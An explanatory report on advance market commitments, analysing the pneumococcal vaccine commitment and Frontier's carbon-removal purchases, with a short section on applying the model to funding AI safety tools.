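# Advance market commitments for AI safety: what the pneumococcal vaccine and carbon removal commitments teach

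## What an advance market commitment is and which problem it solves

An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise, made before suppliers invest, to buy or subsidise a product that meets stated conditions. The product may not exist yet, or may not yet be made at scale. Economists worked out the idea around 2000 for vaccines against diseases of poor countries, which drug companies had little commercial reason to develop. AMCs are still rare. The two best known are a $1.5 billion commitment to a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes severe pneumonia, and Frontier, which buys permanent carbon removal. The payments company Stripe leads Frontier, and the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, put its size at $1.8 billion in August 2026. Whether a government or a coalition could buy AI safety products in the same way depends on what AMCs do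 and which market failures they can fix.

*Making Markets for Vaccines* (Center for Global Development, 2005) sets out a design for a malaria vaccine commitment. The sponsors first write a specification of the conditions a vaccine must meet before they have to pay, and an independent committee judges whether a vaccine meets them. The producer receives $15 for each of the first 200 million treatments, made up of a $1 copayment from the country using the vaccine and a $14 top-up from the sponsors. That makes a market of $3 billion, roughly what a new medicine earns in rich countries. The top-up then ends, and the producer must keep selling the vaccine at a capped tail price of about $1. If nobody develops a vaccine, the sponsors pay nothing.

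### Grants, prizes and purchase orders

A research grant is push funding, which pays for inputs whether or not the work succeeds, while an AMC is pull funding, which pays only for a verified result. The difference matters most when the funder knows less than the researcher, because grant applicants have an incentive to make their projects look promising. Michael Kremer, the economist who did more than anyone to develop the AMC, recalls in *On how to improve world health* (2004) that the US Agency for International Development announced a malaria breakthrough in 1984 and expected a usable vaccine within five years. The agency spent $60 million and got few results, and it discovered that some of the money had gone missing and that the project director had taken kickbacks. Grants still suit basic research, as Kremer argued in *Creating Markets for New Vaccines* (2001), because scientists on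 grants publish quickly, while a firm seeking a large reward would rather keep its findings from competitors.

A prize is also pull funding, but it usually pays one lump sum to whoever succeeds first, while an AMC pays per unit, at scale, to any supplier that qualifies. A prize winner can collect the money for a product that meets the rules but disappoints its users, and can do so without building a factory. Under an AMC, a supplier earns nothing until someone takes delivery, and a later rival with a better product can win the remaining sales.

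In ordinary procurement, a buyer signs with a known supplier for a product that exists or nearly does. An AMC is open to firms the sponsor has never heard of. Christopher Snyder, an economist who helped to design the pneumococcal commitment, calls this "firm-agnostic" in Statecraft's *How to Shape a Market*, an interview about that work. In practice, the distinction is not always clear. The 2005 working group expected to name the suppliers when a vaccine was already in late trials. The Belfer Center's *Using Advance Market Commitments for Public Purpose Technology Development* counts NASA's purchases of commercial cargo flights as an AMC, while Snyder notes that purists would exclude even Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid-19 vaccines, because the government signed with individual manufacturers. For someone designing a commitment, the label matters less than making the promise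 binding before the supplier spends its money and withholding payment until delivery.

### Why useful products go unmade

An AMC is meant to address four market failures in vaccines. One is that vaccines also benefit people who don't pay for them, as when vaccinating a child protects the neighbours. The same thing happens between countries. A malaria vaccine would help many small states, but none of them gains by offering a higher price on its own.

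Copying is another problem for a vaccine's inventor. Competitors can often design around the patent, and brand loyalty gives little protection because governments do most of the buying.

When a patent does keep rivals out, its holder charges a monopoly price far above the cost of production, and people who could have paid that cost go without. Stronger patents would protect the inventor from copying but make this problem worse. An AMC separates the inventor's reward from the price the user pays. The sponsors supply the reward through the top-up, while the copayment and the tail price stay low.

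The remaining problem is hold-up, in which a buyer uses its bargaining power to force the price down after the supplier has made an irreversible investment. Governments are well placed to do this to a vaccine company because they are its main customers, regulate it and rule on its patents.

These failures can leave a very wide gap between a vaccine's value to society and what its developer is paid. Kremer's rough estimate in 2001 was that a malaria vaccine would be good value at $41 per person immunised, but past prices suggested that a developer would probably get no more than $2. For Covid-19 vaccines, the Center for Global Development estimates the value of capacity to the world at $5,800 per course, compared with prices of $6 to $40. Drug research does seem to respond to money. The 2005 report cites a study in which a 1% larger potential market for a type of drug was associated with 4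 to 6% more new drugs of that type.

### Hold-up in numbers

Suppose a firm can develop a vaccine for $800 million and then make each dose for $1. A single donor wants 100 million doses and values each at $15. The vaccine is worth having because it yields $1.5 billion of benefit for a total cost of $900 million.

The firm spends its $800 million before it negotiates a price with the donor. The donor knows that the firm cannot get this money back, and that any price above $1 is better for the firm than no sale. If the donor has all the bargaining power, the price ends up at $1, and the firm loses the whole $800 million. The firm loses money even if the two sides split the difference between $1 and $15 and settle on $8. It then earns $7 a dose above its production cost, or $700 million in all, which leaves it $100 million short. A firm that foresees this never starts, and the world forgoes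 a net gain of $600 million.

If the donor makes a binding promise at the outset to pay $10 a dose, the firm earns $900 million above production costs and makes a profit of $100 million after its other costs. The donor pays $1 billion for doses it values at $1.5 billion. Both do better than they would with no vaccine, and the donor makes this possible by giving up its freedom to bargain later.

A statement of good intentions would not replace a binding commitment. Kremer argues that a government may sincerely want to pay well before the research and just as sincerely want a low price afterwards, when the vaccine exists and the health budget is tight. One drug executive told the 2005 working group, "Our worst nightmare would be to discover a vaccine for AIDS," because he expected that his firm would have to give it away. Congress authorised nearly $6 billion for Project Bioshield, a US programme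 to buy defences against bioterrorism, but fixed no price for any product, so the government could still bargain a developer down. Many of the companies that the working group interviewed thought the law had not gone far enough.

### From *Strong Medicine* to a formal model

The World Health Organization discussed commitments to buy vaccines in 1996, and a coalition of AIDS vaccine groups pressed the idea on the G8 summit in Denver a year later. According to *Harnessing Ideas to Idealism* (Subramanian 2007), Kremer came to the idea through a 1998 paper on buying out patents. He then set out the rationale and design in two papers. In 2004 he and Rachel Glennerster made the full case in a book, *Strong Medicine*, with malaria as the main example. They explained that nobody had yet made such a commitment because it has "no ready-made political constituency", a remark quoted in a Carnegie Council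 review.

The Center for Global Development's working group, which included economists, lawyers and people from public health and biotechnology, turned the proposal in *Strong Medicine* into draft contracts that a finance ministry could use. The book was about vaccines that had yet to be invented, and the group's 2005 report proposed AMCs for vaccines in late trials as well. *Making Practical Markets for Vaccines*, a critique published in September 2005, called the report poor advice to governments and foundations.

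When five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007, they chose pneumococcus over malaria. Snyder's explanation to Statecraft is that a malaria pilot could succeed and still look like a failure. If an AMC multiplied malaria research tenfold and doubled the chance of a vaccine from 10% to 20%, it would be a great success, but there would still be an 80% chance of ending with no vaccine.

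Kremer, Levin and Snyder's *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (2020) gave the first formal analysis of how an AMC changes a firm's decisions, after the pilot was designed. All three had sat on the expert group that changed the pilot's design, so their finding that the theory supports the change is partly a judgment of their own work. Anyone can check the mathematics, though, and most people would not guess its main result.

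### Close and distant targets

*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020), a short review of theory and experience, explains why an advance market commitment has to serve different purposes for technologically close and distant targets. A close target is in late development and mainly lacks production capacity, while a distant target still needs research.

When the target is close, most of the research money has already been spent, and the danger is that the firm will build too small a plant. A firm may never start work on a distant target.

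The firm's private knowledge also changes as the product develops. Early on, researchers know better than the sponsor whether their approach will work, and an AMC handles this by paying only for success. Later, published trials show everyone that the product works, but the firm knows its production costs and the sponsor does not. The expert group for the pneumococcal pilot interviewed industry insiders and consultants at some expense and still could not narrow the range of plausible costs. A distant target can therefore cost the sponsor less, even though the reward must also cover research. If neither side knows the production cost when they sign, the firm cannot profit from knowing more than the sponsor. Kremer and colleagues show that the resulting saving sometimes exceeds the extra research cost.

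Nobody can fully describe a product that does not exist yet, so when it is still far from being developed, a supplier may meet every written condition with something users do not want. The sponsor could reserve a broad right to reject such a product, but that brings back the hold-up problem, because the sponsor can then threaten to reject a good product unless the supplier lowers its price.

The copayment offers a solution. In the model, the sponsor cannot be relied on to reject a useless product itself. If its money is in an escrow account that releases funds only when products are delivered, the sponsor and the firm both gain by trading even a useless product, because the trade releases money they can share. A firm that foresees this has no reason to do the research. But a user who must pay even a small copayment will refuse a useless product, so the firm earns nothing from it. Kremer and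 colleagues call this a "kill switch". The copayment matters less for a close target, because the sponsor can inspect the product before signing. It always carries some risk, because setting it too high keeps a good product from people who need it.

Opinions differ on which targets to fund. The Belfer Center brief favours fields where basic research exists and a buyer can specify what it wants in five to seven years. Kremer and colleagues suspect that distant targets would bring larger benefits overall, but concede that politicians prefer results while they are still in office.

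### How a subsidy can buy no extra capacity

In the formal model for a close target with a single supplier, the firm first builds its plant, then bargains with the donor and receives a share β of the gains from trade, between 0 and 1. Let c be the cost of making one dose and κ the yearly cost of having the capacity to make it. If one owner controlled both the donor's budget and the factory, it would add capacity until the last dose was worth c + κ. A separate firm stops sooner, when the last dose is worth c + κ/β, because it pays all of κ but keeps only the share β of what the capacity earns.

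To illustrate the loss with invented numbers, suppose the first dose each year is worth $10 to the donor, and the value of a further dose falls by $1 for every 10 million doses. Suppose also that c is $1, κ is $3 and β is one half. A single owner would build capacity for 60 million doses a year, where the last dose is worth $4. The separate firm would build capacity for only 30 million, where the last dose is worth $7.

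Now the donor adds an AMC in its simplest form, a fund in escrow that pays a fixed top-up on every dose until the money runs out. The firm still builds capacity for 30 million doses a year. A bigger plant would empty the fund sooner but not make it larger, and waiting costs the firm nothing because the unspent money earns interest. In the algebra, the AMC adds βF to the firm's profit, where F is the size of the fund. That amount is the same at any capacity, so even doubling F would not increase the number of doses produced each year.

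The remedy is to tie the money to capacity. Under a supply commitment the sponsor names a target quantity, and a firm that supplies half of it can draw only half of the fund. A forcing contract goes further and pays only if the firm produces the full efficient quantity. With the same numbers and interest at 5%, the model's formulas give these results:

| Arrangement | Doses a year | Fund |
|---|---|---|
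| No commitment | 30 million | None |
| Top-up on each dose until the fund runs out | 30 million | Any size |
| Best supply commitment | 40 million | $800 million |
| Forcing contract | 60 million | $900 million |

In theory, the forcing contract is clearly the best design. But it requires the sponsor to know the efficient quantity and therefore the firm's costs, which the expert group could not find out. The pneumococcal pilot used a supply commitment instead. Paying the firm directly to build a plant looks simpler still, but Kremer and colleagues point out that the firm could build a shabby one and abandon it, or sell the building after being paid.

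This result assumes that interest stays in the fund; if the interest goes back to the donor, the firm has some reason to hurry. Competition raises capacity by itself, but in the model the plain top-up still adds nothing to capacity as long as capacity starts out scarce. The result also applies only to capacity. Whether to do the research at all is a yes-or-no decision that depends on the total reward, and a firm will invest if its ordinary profit plus βF covers the cost of the research. The same plain top-up that is useless for a close target can therefore bring a distant one into existence. Once the product exists, the capacity problem returns, so a sponsor who wants wide use as well as an invention needs a large enough fund and a rule that links payment to supply.

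### Similar failures in AI safety

AI safety may suffer from similar market failures, though the argument rests on analogy. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They might buy interpretability tools, which explain or predict a model's behaviour from its internal workings, or improvements in robustness, which is how well a model or safeguard keeps working under unusual inputs or deliberate attack. If such a product prevents a serious accident, much of the benefit goes to people who never bought it. Competitors can copy a published method, while a supplier that kept its method secret could charge more than smaller developers would pay. An independent supplier would also face a few very large customers, who could wait until it had spent its money and then push the price down or build their own version. The analogy is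 weaker on poverty, which explains much of the missing market for vaccines. Frontier developers can afford safety products, but they may not pay for the benefits that go to everyone else. Software also needs no factory, so what many safety products lack is probably research. That would make them distant targets, the kind for which it is hardest to write a specification and most useful to have paying users judge the product.

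## How the pneumococcal vaccine commitment worked and what it achieved

According to Gavi, the partnership that buys vaccines for poor countries, six donors pledged $1.5 billion for the pneumococcal vaccine: Italy $635 million, the United Kingdom $485 million, Canada $200 million, Russia $80 million, and Norway and the Gates Foundation $50 million each. Gavi ran the scheme, the World Bank held the money, and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, signed the contracts with suppliers. The scheme opened in 2009 to 73 countries. The World Health Organization (WHO) had estimated that pneumococcus killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year.

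Pneumococcus was a close target because one vaccine was already on sale and two successors were in late trials. Prevnar, from the drug company Wyeth, had been sold in the United States since 2000, but it covered only seven of about 90 strains and missed some that were common in poor countries. The successors were a ten-strain vaccine from GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) and a thirteen-strain one from Wyeth, which Pfizer later bought.

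### The specification

The sponsors called their specification a target product profile. To qualify, a vaccine had to contain strains that accounted for at least 60% of invasive pneumococcal disease among young children in the region where it would be used, and it had to include strains 1, 5 and 14. Prevnar lacks strains 1 and 5, so it did not qualify, while both successors contain all three. WHO's *Target Product Profile (TPP) for the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* also required that infants need no more than three doses in their first year and that the first dose work at six weeks of age or earlier. The vaccine had to be a liquid, come in single-dose or small multi-dose containers, and keep for at least two years at 2 to 8 °C.

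Suppliers had to show that the immune response to their vaccines was no worse than the response to a licensed vaccine. Earlier trials had linked a certain level of antibodies in the blood to protection, so a blood test could replace a much larger trial of whether the vaccine prevented disease. The sponsor of a new kind of product would have no such benchmark.

Gavi's *Target Product Profile (TPP) for the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* explains why the sponsors chose 60%. Six or seven strains were enough to reach 60% in every region, but reaching 80% would have taken two to eight more in most regions and fourteen more in Asia. Each extra strain makes a vaccine harder to manufacture, so a moderate threshold would let more suppliers qualify.

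The threshold also had to preserve the health benefit that justified the spending. In a trial in the Gambia, vaccination prevented half of all invasive pneumococcal disease and reduced child deaths from any cause by 16%. These vaccines prevent about 88% of the invasive disease caused by the strains they target. To halve the total, a vaccine must target strains that cause 57% of it (88% of 57% is 50%). The sponsors rounded this figure up to set the threshold.

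Once the specification was in force, an independent assessment committee could relax it but never tighten it. The committee also had to use strain data from 2008, even if newer data appeared. A supplier could therefore build a factory without fearing that the standard would rise. But the sponsors could not raise it if different strains began to cause most of the disease.

A specification for a nearly finished product invites lobbying, because each firm knows which wording would admit its own product and exclude a rival's. Kremer and colleagues warn of this. They also warn that if the sponsors choose the disease before working out the terms, the people negotiating those terms will care more about getting a product to market than about saving money already set aside for it. One remedy is to have several groups design AMCs for different products and compete for the funding. Snyder told Statecraft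 that a firm would then have less reason to exaggerate its costs, because an expensive disease might not win the funding.

A vaccine had to pass two checks before UNICEF paid for it. WHO had to prequalify it, which means approving its quality for purchase by UN agencies, and the assessment committee had to confirm that it met the specification. UNICEF could sign a provisional contract during these checks. GSK and Pfizer both signed in March 2010, and the committee approved GSK's vaccine that April and Pfizer's in August.

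### The contracts and the share rule

Each supplier promised a fixed number of doses a year for ten years, at a tail price of no more than $3.50 a dose. Gavi estimated the total need at 200 million doses a year, and a supplier that promised a given share of those doses secured the same share of the $1.5 billion fund. In the first round, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the need, so each secured $225 million.

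The top-up added $3.50 to the supplier's price for each early dose, bringing it to $7.00. $225 million pays the top-up on about 64 million doses, which is 21% of the 300 million in the contract and a little over two years' supply at 30 million a year. The supplier receives only the tail price of $3.50 for the other 236 million. Its revenue over ten years is $1.275 billion, an average of $4.25 a dose. The share is 21% whatever the size of the contract, because a firm that promises twice as many doses also gets twice as much of the fund.

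When tail prices later fell, the top-up appears to have grown so that suppliers still earned $7.00 on each early dose. UNICEF (2024) describes a subsidy of up to $5.00 a dose, which is the difference between $7.00 and the scheme's lowest tail price of $2.00. A supplier at that tail price would use up its share of the fund after supplying 15% of its doses.

The poorest countries paid $0.20 of the $3.50 tail price as a copayment, and Gavi paid the remaining $3.30. Countries with higher incomes paid more each year, in some cases up to the full price. The top-up fund was therefore the smaller part of the bill, and a sponsor that sets aside money only for the top-up has not funded the whole commitment. In *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines*, Snyder, Begor and Berndt calculated in 2011 that Gavi would have to spend $6.3 billion of its own money if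 suppliers delivered 200 million doses a year for ten years. Deliveries fell short of that, and Snyder later told Statecraft that Gavi had spent $3.3 billion.

The contract bound the supplier more tightly than the buyer. A supplier had to deliver whatever Gavi ordered, up to the promised amount, but Gavi did not have to order anything. UNICEF guaranteed to buy only 20% of the promised annual supply in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third. For a contract of 30 million doses a year, the guarantee covered 13.5 million doses, less than 5% of the contract's total.

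Even this small guarantee may have mattered. Snyder and colleagues modelled a supplier that thinks full demand and no demand are equally likely. It promises nothing without a guarantee, but all 200 million doses a year with the pilot's guarantee. They argue that the party best able to influence demand should carry the risk, and that Gavi could do more than a vaccine company to help countries introduce the vaccine. The model also supports the share rule, which ties payment to capacity. When demand is certain, a single supplier provides 200 million doses a year under the rule and 55 million without it.

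### Five rounds of contracts

UNICEF signed contracts in five rounds, which Gavi's *1st supply agreements* lists:

| Date | Supplier | Doses a year | Tail price at signing | Share of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | GSK | 30 million | $3.50 | $225 million |
| March 2010 | Pfizer | 30 million | $3.50 | $225 million |
| December 2011 | GSK | 18 million | $3.50 | $135 million |
| December 2011 | Pfizer | 18 million | $3.50 | $135 million |
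| July 2013 | GSK | 24 million | $3.40 | $180 million |
| July 2013 | Pfizer | 26 million | $3.40 | $195 million |
| April 2018 | Pfizer | 19 million | $2.95 | $142.5 million |
| June 2020 | Serum Institute of India | 10 million | $2.00 | $75 million |

In each of the first four rounds, UNICEF ordered less than Gavi's forecast of future demand, holding back the rest to attract new suppliers and lower prices. Kremer and colleagues think that offering the full amount sooner could have brought greater health benefits, though they accept that holding some back may have encouraged the Serum Institute to enter the market. Money was probably a factor too. Snyder recalls that Gavi worried the scheme would use up all its resources, at a time when the financial crisis was straining aid budgets.

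The two large suppliers cut their prices slowly. GSK went from $3.50 a dose to $3.05 in 2017, and Pfizer reached $2.90 a dose in 2019 for four-dose vials. Pfizer made its first cut in 2013, in exchange for Gavi taking on more of the risk of low demand. Gavi guaranteed payment of the tail price on 80% of the doses due between 2013 and 2015, and Pfizer applied its lower price to the doses still outstanding under its earlier contracts.

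The Serum Institute's vaccine passed WHO prequalification in December 2019, and its contract the following June set a tail price about 30% below Pfizer's. The vaccine had also received substantial push funding, so it cannot be credited entirely to the AMC. *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender* (Usher, 2020) reported that donors moved the fund's remaining money to a new fund for Covid-19 vaccines two days after the signing. The five rounds had allocated $1.3125 billion, so $187.5 million never went to a pneumococcal supplier.

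The Serum Institute has since lowered its price to $1.55 a dose, according to Stop Pneumonia's *Historic Milestone*. Stop Pneumonia's *SECURE PCV* (2026) counts only nine low- and middle-income countries using this vaccine, the cheapest available, including India and Kenya. Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report* for 2019 anticipated this problem. A new supplier can offer its lowest price only when it sells in large volumes, but countries may not switch until the price is low. The report suggested that Gavi could solve this by taking on some of the new supplier's demand risk.

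### Doses, coverage and lives

Suppliers delivered 7 million doses in 2010, 58 million in 2013, 164 million in 2016, and between 149 and 161 million a year for the rest of the decade. Gavi had wanted 200 million a year by 2015, but deliveries had still not reached that level by 2019. By then, 60 of the 73 countries had introduced the vaccine. Coverage, the share of infants who receive the full course, rose from 1% in 2010 to 48% in 2018 across all 73 countries.

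Coverage lagged well behind the number of participating countries, largely because India, which has far more children than any other country in the scheme, did not begin until 2017, and then only in five states. A lower copayment might have persuaded India to join sooner. Kremer and colleagues calculate that dropping the $0.20 copayment everywhere would have been worthwhile if it raised the number of vaccinated children by about 5%, assuming the money could otherwise have bought a year of healthy life for only $150. India would have enlarged the programme by 53%, so a 9% chance of persuading it would have been enough. The copayment was also little needed as a test of the product, because the vaccine was a technologically close target.

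India has since reached 97% coverage, which has raised the average. Across the 57 countries that Gavi now supports, down from the original 73, coverage rose from 56% in 2019 to 75% in 2024, and Gavi attributes most of the rise in the final year to India. WHO (2025) puts worldwide coverage at 67% for 2024, so children in Gavi-supported countries are now more likely than the average child to get the vaccine. Stop Pneumonia's more recent worldwide figure is 71%.

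Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives. The number matches a projection in Gavi's 2019 report, which expected the vaccine to avert more than 700,000 deaths by 2020 in the countries Gavi supports. This estimate is for the vaccine as a whole, and some of the children saved would have received a vaccine without an AMC. The scheme originally aimed to prevent seven million deaths by 2030.

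Estimates of the vaccine's cost-effectiveness also vary widely. A 2011 study cited by Kremer and colleagues estimated that saving a year of healthy life would cost $83. Chen et al. (2024), using evidence from actual vaccination programmes in poorer countries, estimated 851 international dollars, which adjust for local prices. The two figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is large. Chen et al. also estimated that vaccination would prevent 5.3% of pneumococcal deaths among children under five between 2000 and 2030.

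WHO says that these deaths fell by 51% between 2000 and 2015 and largely credits the vaccine, but other causes must explain much of the fall. Most of the deaths occurred in countries that Gavi supported, where vaccine coverage was 1% in 2010 and only 37% in 2015.

### How much the commitment caused

The GSK and Pfizer vaccines would probably have been developed without the AMC. GSK's vaccine won European approval in March 2009, before the scheme opened. Snyder told Statecraft that the firms would likely have done the research anyway, to sell a better vaccine to rich countries. Gavi's final evaluation, which drew on interviews with 71 experts, found no evidence that the AMC had sped up research on vaccines already in development. Faster development was the first of the scheme's official objectives, but in a press release from Gavi (2020), an official said that it had "now achieved everything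 it set out to do". The evaluation did credit the AMC with encouraging suppliers to put several doses in one vial, which lowered costs and made it easier to increase supply.

There is better evidence that the AMC increased supply. The evaluation concluded that it made manufacturers more confident of demand and so helped to expand supply, especially up to 2016. But the AMC did not prevent early shortages. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity, reports in its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) that supply fell short by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014. This delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries and left an estimated 26 million newborns without access to it.

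The two accounts disagree about why. MSF blames early forecasts that were too low and firms that built only enough capacity to meet their contracts. The evaluation found that the forecasts were persistently too optimistic, which made manufacturers trust Gavi less. Both could be right if Gavi underestimated demand at first and overestimated it later. Either way, the forecast determined how much capacity suppliers were willing to build, and the share rule could not correct forecasting errors.

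Nobody can observe what would have happened without the AMC, so researchers compare the pneumococcal vaccine with others. Kremer and colleagues compared it with the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in children. According to Snyder, Gavi spent a similar amount on the rotavirus vaccine over a similar period but used an ordinary advance purchase. For each vaccine, Kremer and colleagues divided coverage in the 73 countries by coverage worldwide. A ratio of 1 means children in those countries are as likely to be vaccinated as the average child worldwide. Measured from each vaccine's introduction, the pneumococcal ratio reached 1 almost five years faster than the rotavirus ratio.

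They then used the difference between the ratios to estimate how many additional children were vaccinated. As an invented example, suppose that at some point after introduction the pneumococcal ratio is 0.9, the rotavirus ratio is 0.5, worldwide pneumococcal coverage is 40%, and the 73 countries have 75 million infants. At the rotavirus pace, coverage in those countries would have been lower by 0.4 times 40%, or 16 percentage points, which is 12 million children in that year. With the real numbers, the total over the years is 67 million children. At three doses per child and 0.063 years of healthy life gained per dose, that is more than 12 million years of healthy life.

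This comparison, which Snyder himself calls "just two data points", is weak evidence for the AMC, mainly because rotavirus vaccine had its own problems. Snyder and colleagues noted in 2011 that a shift in funding priorities and early worries about the vaccine's safety in developing countries may have slowed its rollout. The AMC's estimated effect would be smaller if the comparison were with a vaccine that had no AMC but rolled out faster.

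For pneumococcus, Kremer and colleagues count from 2008, when the newer vaccines were about to arrive, but Prevnar had already been on sale for eight years. Counting from its launch would remove the five-year lead. Starting in 2008 is defensible because the AMC was for the newer vaccines, but it favours the AMC. The estimate of healthy life per dose is also old. The burden of pneumococcal disease in poor countries had been falling for two decades before the scheme began, so each dose may have done less good than the calculation assumes. But the calculation leaves out any benefit from vaccines arriving sooner.

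Other comparisons point the same way. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation*, from 2015, found that pneumococcal vaccine coverage was three to four times that of the vaccines against rotavirus and Hib, a cause of meningitis, at the same stage. The final evaluation added HPV vaccine to the comparison and again concluded that the AMC had probably raised coverage. Snyder and colleagues compared the newer pneumococcal vaccines with Prevnar, an earlier vaccine against the same disease. Prevnar first reached a Gavi-supported country nine years after it was introduced in rich countries, while the newer vaccines arrived with almost no delay.

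Together these comparisons make it likely that the pneumococcal effort as a whole sped up the rollout, but they cannot separate the AMC's effect from everything else. WHO had recommended the vaccine before the scheme began, other programmes were helping countries to introduce it, and, according to the final evaluation, demand might have been high anyway because the disease killed so many children. The fund and Gavi's own spending totalled almost $5 billion, which would have bought a lot of vaccine under any kind of contract.

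### Did the donors pay too much?

The academics Donald Light and Andrew Farlow were among the scheme's early critics. MSF argues that the sponsors misread the problem. A pneumococcal vaccine had existed since 2000, but poor countries went without it because it was too expensive. GSK and Pfizer had already begun work on its successors, so they needed little encouragement to finish them. Yet they received 82% of the fund. The scheme had no plan for transferring their technology to manufacturers in developing countries, and the Serum Institute's executive director complained that those manufacturers were left with "maybe a few crumbs".

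MSF argues that the designers had too little information about costs and too few people who knew the industry. With more of both, they might have set a lower price ceiling that the firms would still have accepted. MSF also worries about countries that lose Gavi's support as they grow richer and must then pay the whole tail price themselves.

Some of the evidence supports this view. One of the two firms probably had much higher production costs than the other, yet both signed at $3.50 and stayed when the price fell to $2.90. Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one of them would probably have taken less from the start. The top-up also looks generous beside the cost of a factory. GSK opened a $411 million plant in Singapore in 2009 with capacity for 300 million doses a year. A tenth of that capacity, enough for GSK's first contract, cost about $41 million, while the top-up on the contract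 was worth $225 million. This comparison leaves out the cost of research and trials, but GSK expected to recover some of that from sales in rich countries.

Kremer and colleagues reply that the price should be judged against the lowest price at which a firm will take part, not against production cost. That lowest price can be well above the firm's costs. For example, a firm may fear that a low price for poor countries will lead richer ones to demand the same. Countries in the Americas with relatively low incomes were paying $12 or more a dose, and the US government was paying $137. A firm with that much revenue at stake might turn down a contract that covers its costs.

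Kremer and colleagues argue mainly that paying too little does more harm than paying too much. If the donors had offered $2.00 instead of $3.50 and the firms had accepted, the donors would have saved $1.50 a dose to spend on other health programmes. But if the firms had refused, the children would have got no vaccine. Kremer and colleagues estimate the benefit of a dose at 0.063 years of healthy life. At the lower price, a dose would cost the donors $3.55, made up of the $2.00 tail price, an average top-up of $0.75 and $1.00 for delivery, less the $0.20 copayment.

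The answer depends on what else the money could achieve. If other programmes can save a year of healthy life for $1,638, the $1.50 saving buys about 0.0009 years. A refusal would lose the 0.063 years from the dose, but the unspent $3.55 would buy about 0.002 years elsewhere, so the net loss would be about 0.061 years. Dividing 0.0009 by 0.061 gives 1.5%, so $3.50 is the better offer if the chance of refusal is higher than that.

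Kremer and colleagues put the break-even risk at 4% in their main text, but the calculation in their appendix gives 1.5% on what seems to be the same assumption. The appendix also shows that the break-even risk depends heavily on how much it costs other programmes to save a year of healthy life. It is 0.5% if they need $4,914, 5.4% if they need $500 and 25.4% if they need $150. A donor with very good alternatives can therefore justify bargaining much harder.

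The benefit per dose matters just as much. If each dose added only a tenth of the assumed 0.063 years of healthy life, a year of healthy life would cost about $800, close to the figure in Chen et al., and the break-even risk would rise from 1.5% to about 22%. The case for paying generously is therefore much weaker when it is uncertain whether the product is worth many times its price.

Uncertainty about costs is another reason to offer a higher price. In Snyder and colleagues' model, the designer knows only that a dose costs between $3.00 and $4.00 to make. At a tail price of $3.50, a supplier with costs of $3.80 or more does not participate. At $3.75, every supplier participates, and the net benefit rises from $7.5 billion to $8.7 billion even though the donors pay more for each dose.

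In these calculations, a refusal is final. Real donors could have started at $2.00 and raised the offer if firms refused, so a refusal would have delayed the programme rather than ended it. But people would still have died because of the delay, and firms that expected a second offer would have had good reason to turn down the first.

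## How Frontier buys carbon removal and what has been delivered

Frontier picks its suppliers one at a time and negotiates a separate price with each, whereas the vaccine sponsors offered the same terms to every supplier that met their specification. It buys tons of carbon dioxide removed from the atmosphere, to be stored for more than 1,000 years. Some suppliers capture the gas with fans and pump it underground, while others bury plant waste, spread crushed rock on fields, or make seawater more alkaline so that it absorbs more carbon dioxide. Frontier (2025) estimates that the world will need to remove 5 to 10 billion tons a year by 2050. But hardly anyone gains directly from buying a ton, so few companies had a reason to develop the technology.

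Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey launched Frontier in 2022, pledging to spend $925 million on carbon removal by 2030. One of its founders explains the figure in Works in Progress' *How to start an advance market commitment* (2024). The world had spent about $30 million on carbon removal by then, so a pledge of roughly $1 billion would raise demand about thirtyfold. The team very roughly estimated that bringing enough methods below $100 a ton would take tens of billions of dollars, so the pledge could only start a market. They argued over whether to do it at all, and went ahead because early purchases would give governments time to create lasting demand. They approached nearly 100 companies, and most were not interested.

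Stripe owns Frontier, which acts for the buyers but does not hold their money. Each buyer signs an agreement that sets its total commitment and how much Frontier can commit each year. When Frontier finds a supplier, every buyer signs its own contract with that supplier and pays it directly. The supplier therefore depends on each buyer to stay solvent and pay, whereas the World Bank held the vaccine donors' money. The buyers can count the tons they receive towards their climate targets.

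### Prepurchases and offtakes

Frontier buys carbon removal in two ways. The first, a prepurchase, is a small order that the buyers pay for in advance, usually so that a young company can run its first pilot. According to Frontier's *Apply for innovation funds*, these orders are now worth about $250,000 to $1.5 million each. If the company fails, the buyers lose their money, so a prepurchase is closer to push funding than to an AMC. Frontier also makes research grants of up to about $750,000.

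Most of the money goes to offtake agreements, in which the buyers promise to buy a set number of tons over several years at an agreed price and pay only on delivery. These contracts help suppliers borrow to build new plants, because banks are more willing to lend when someone has already agreed to buy the output. By January 2025, about three quarters of the companies with offtakes had started with a prepurchase.

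Vaulted Deep, a Houston company that injects organic waste into deep wells, followed this route. In September 2023, the week it separated from its parent company, Frontier's buyers prepaid for 1,666 tons. The chief executive told Latitude Media that the order helped the company raise $8 million from investors, and that Frontier's vetting had mattered more than the size of the order. Frontier suggested an offtake late that year, and the buyers signed one in May 2024. They agreed to pay $58.3 million for 152,480 tons by 2027, according to Bioenergy News' *Frontier facilitates $58.3m biomass carbon removal and storage deal with Vaulted Deep*. That is $382 a ton, with options to buy later tons for less. The price allowed Vaulted to run wells taken over from other industries, which were less efficient than the ones it planned to build.

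### From application to payment

Frontier's *Apply for offtake* describes the current application process. Companies first send a short expression of interest, and Frontier invites some of them to submit a full application with a detailed cost projection. Frontier's staff and outside experts in science, business and governance review the application and send the company questions. If the answers satisfy them, the staff spend about half a day at the site, reviewing performance data and inspecting the equipment. They then write a memo for the buyers on the project's potential and risks, and the buyers can question the company themselves. The two sides discuss price, volume and timing while the staff write the memo.

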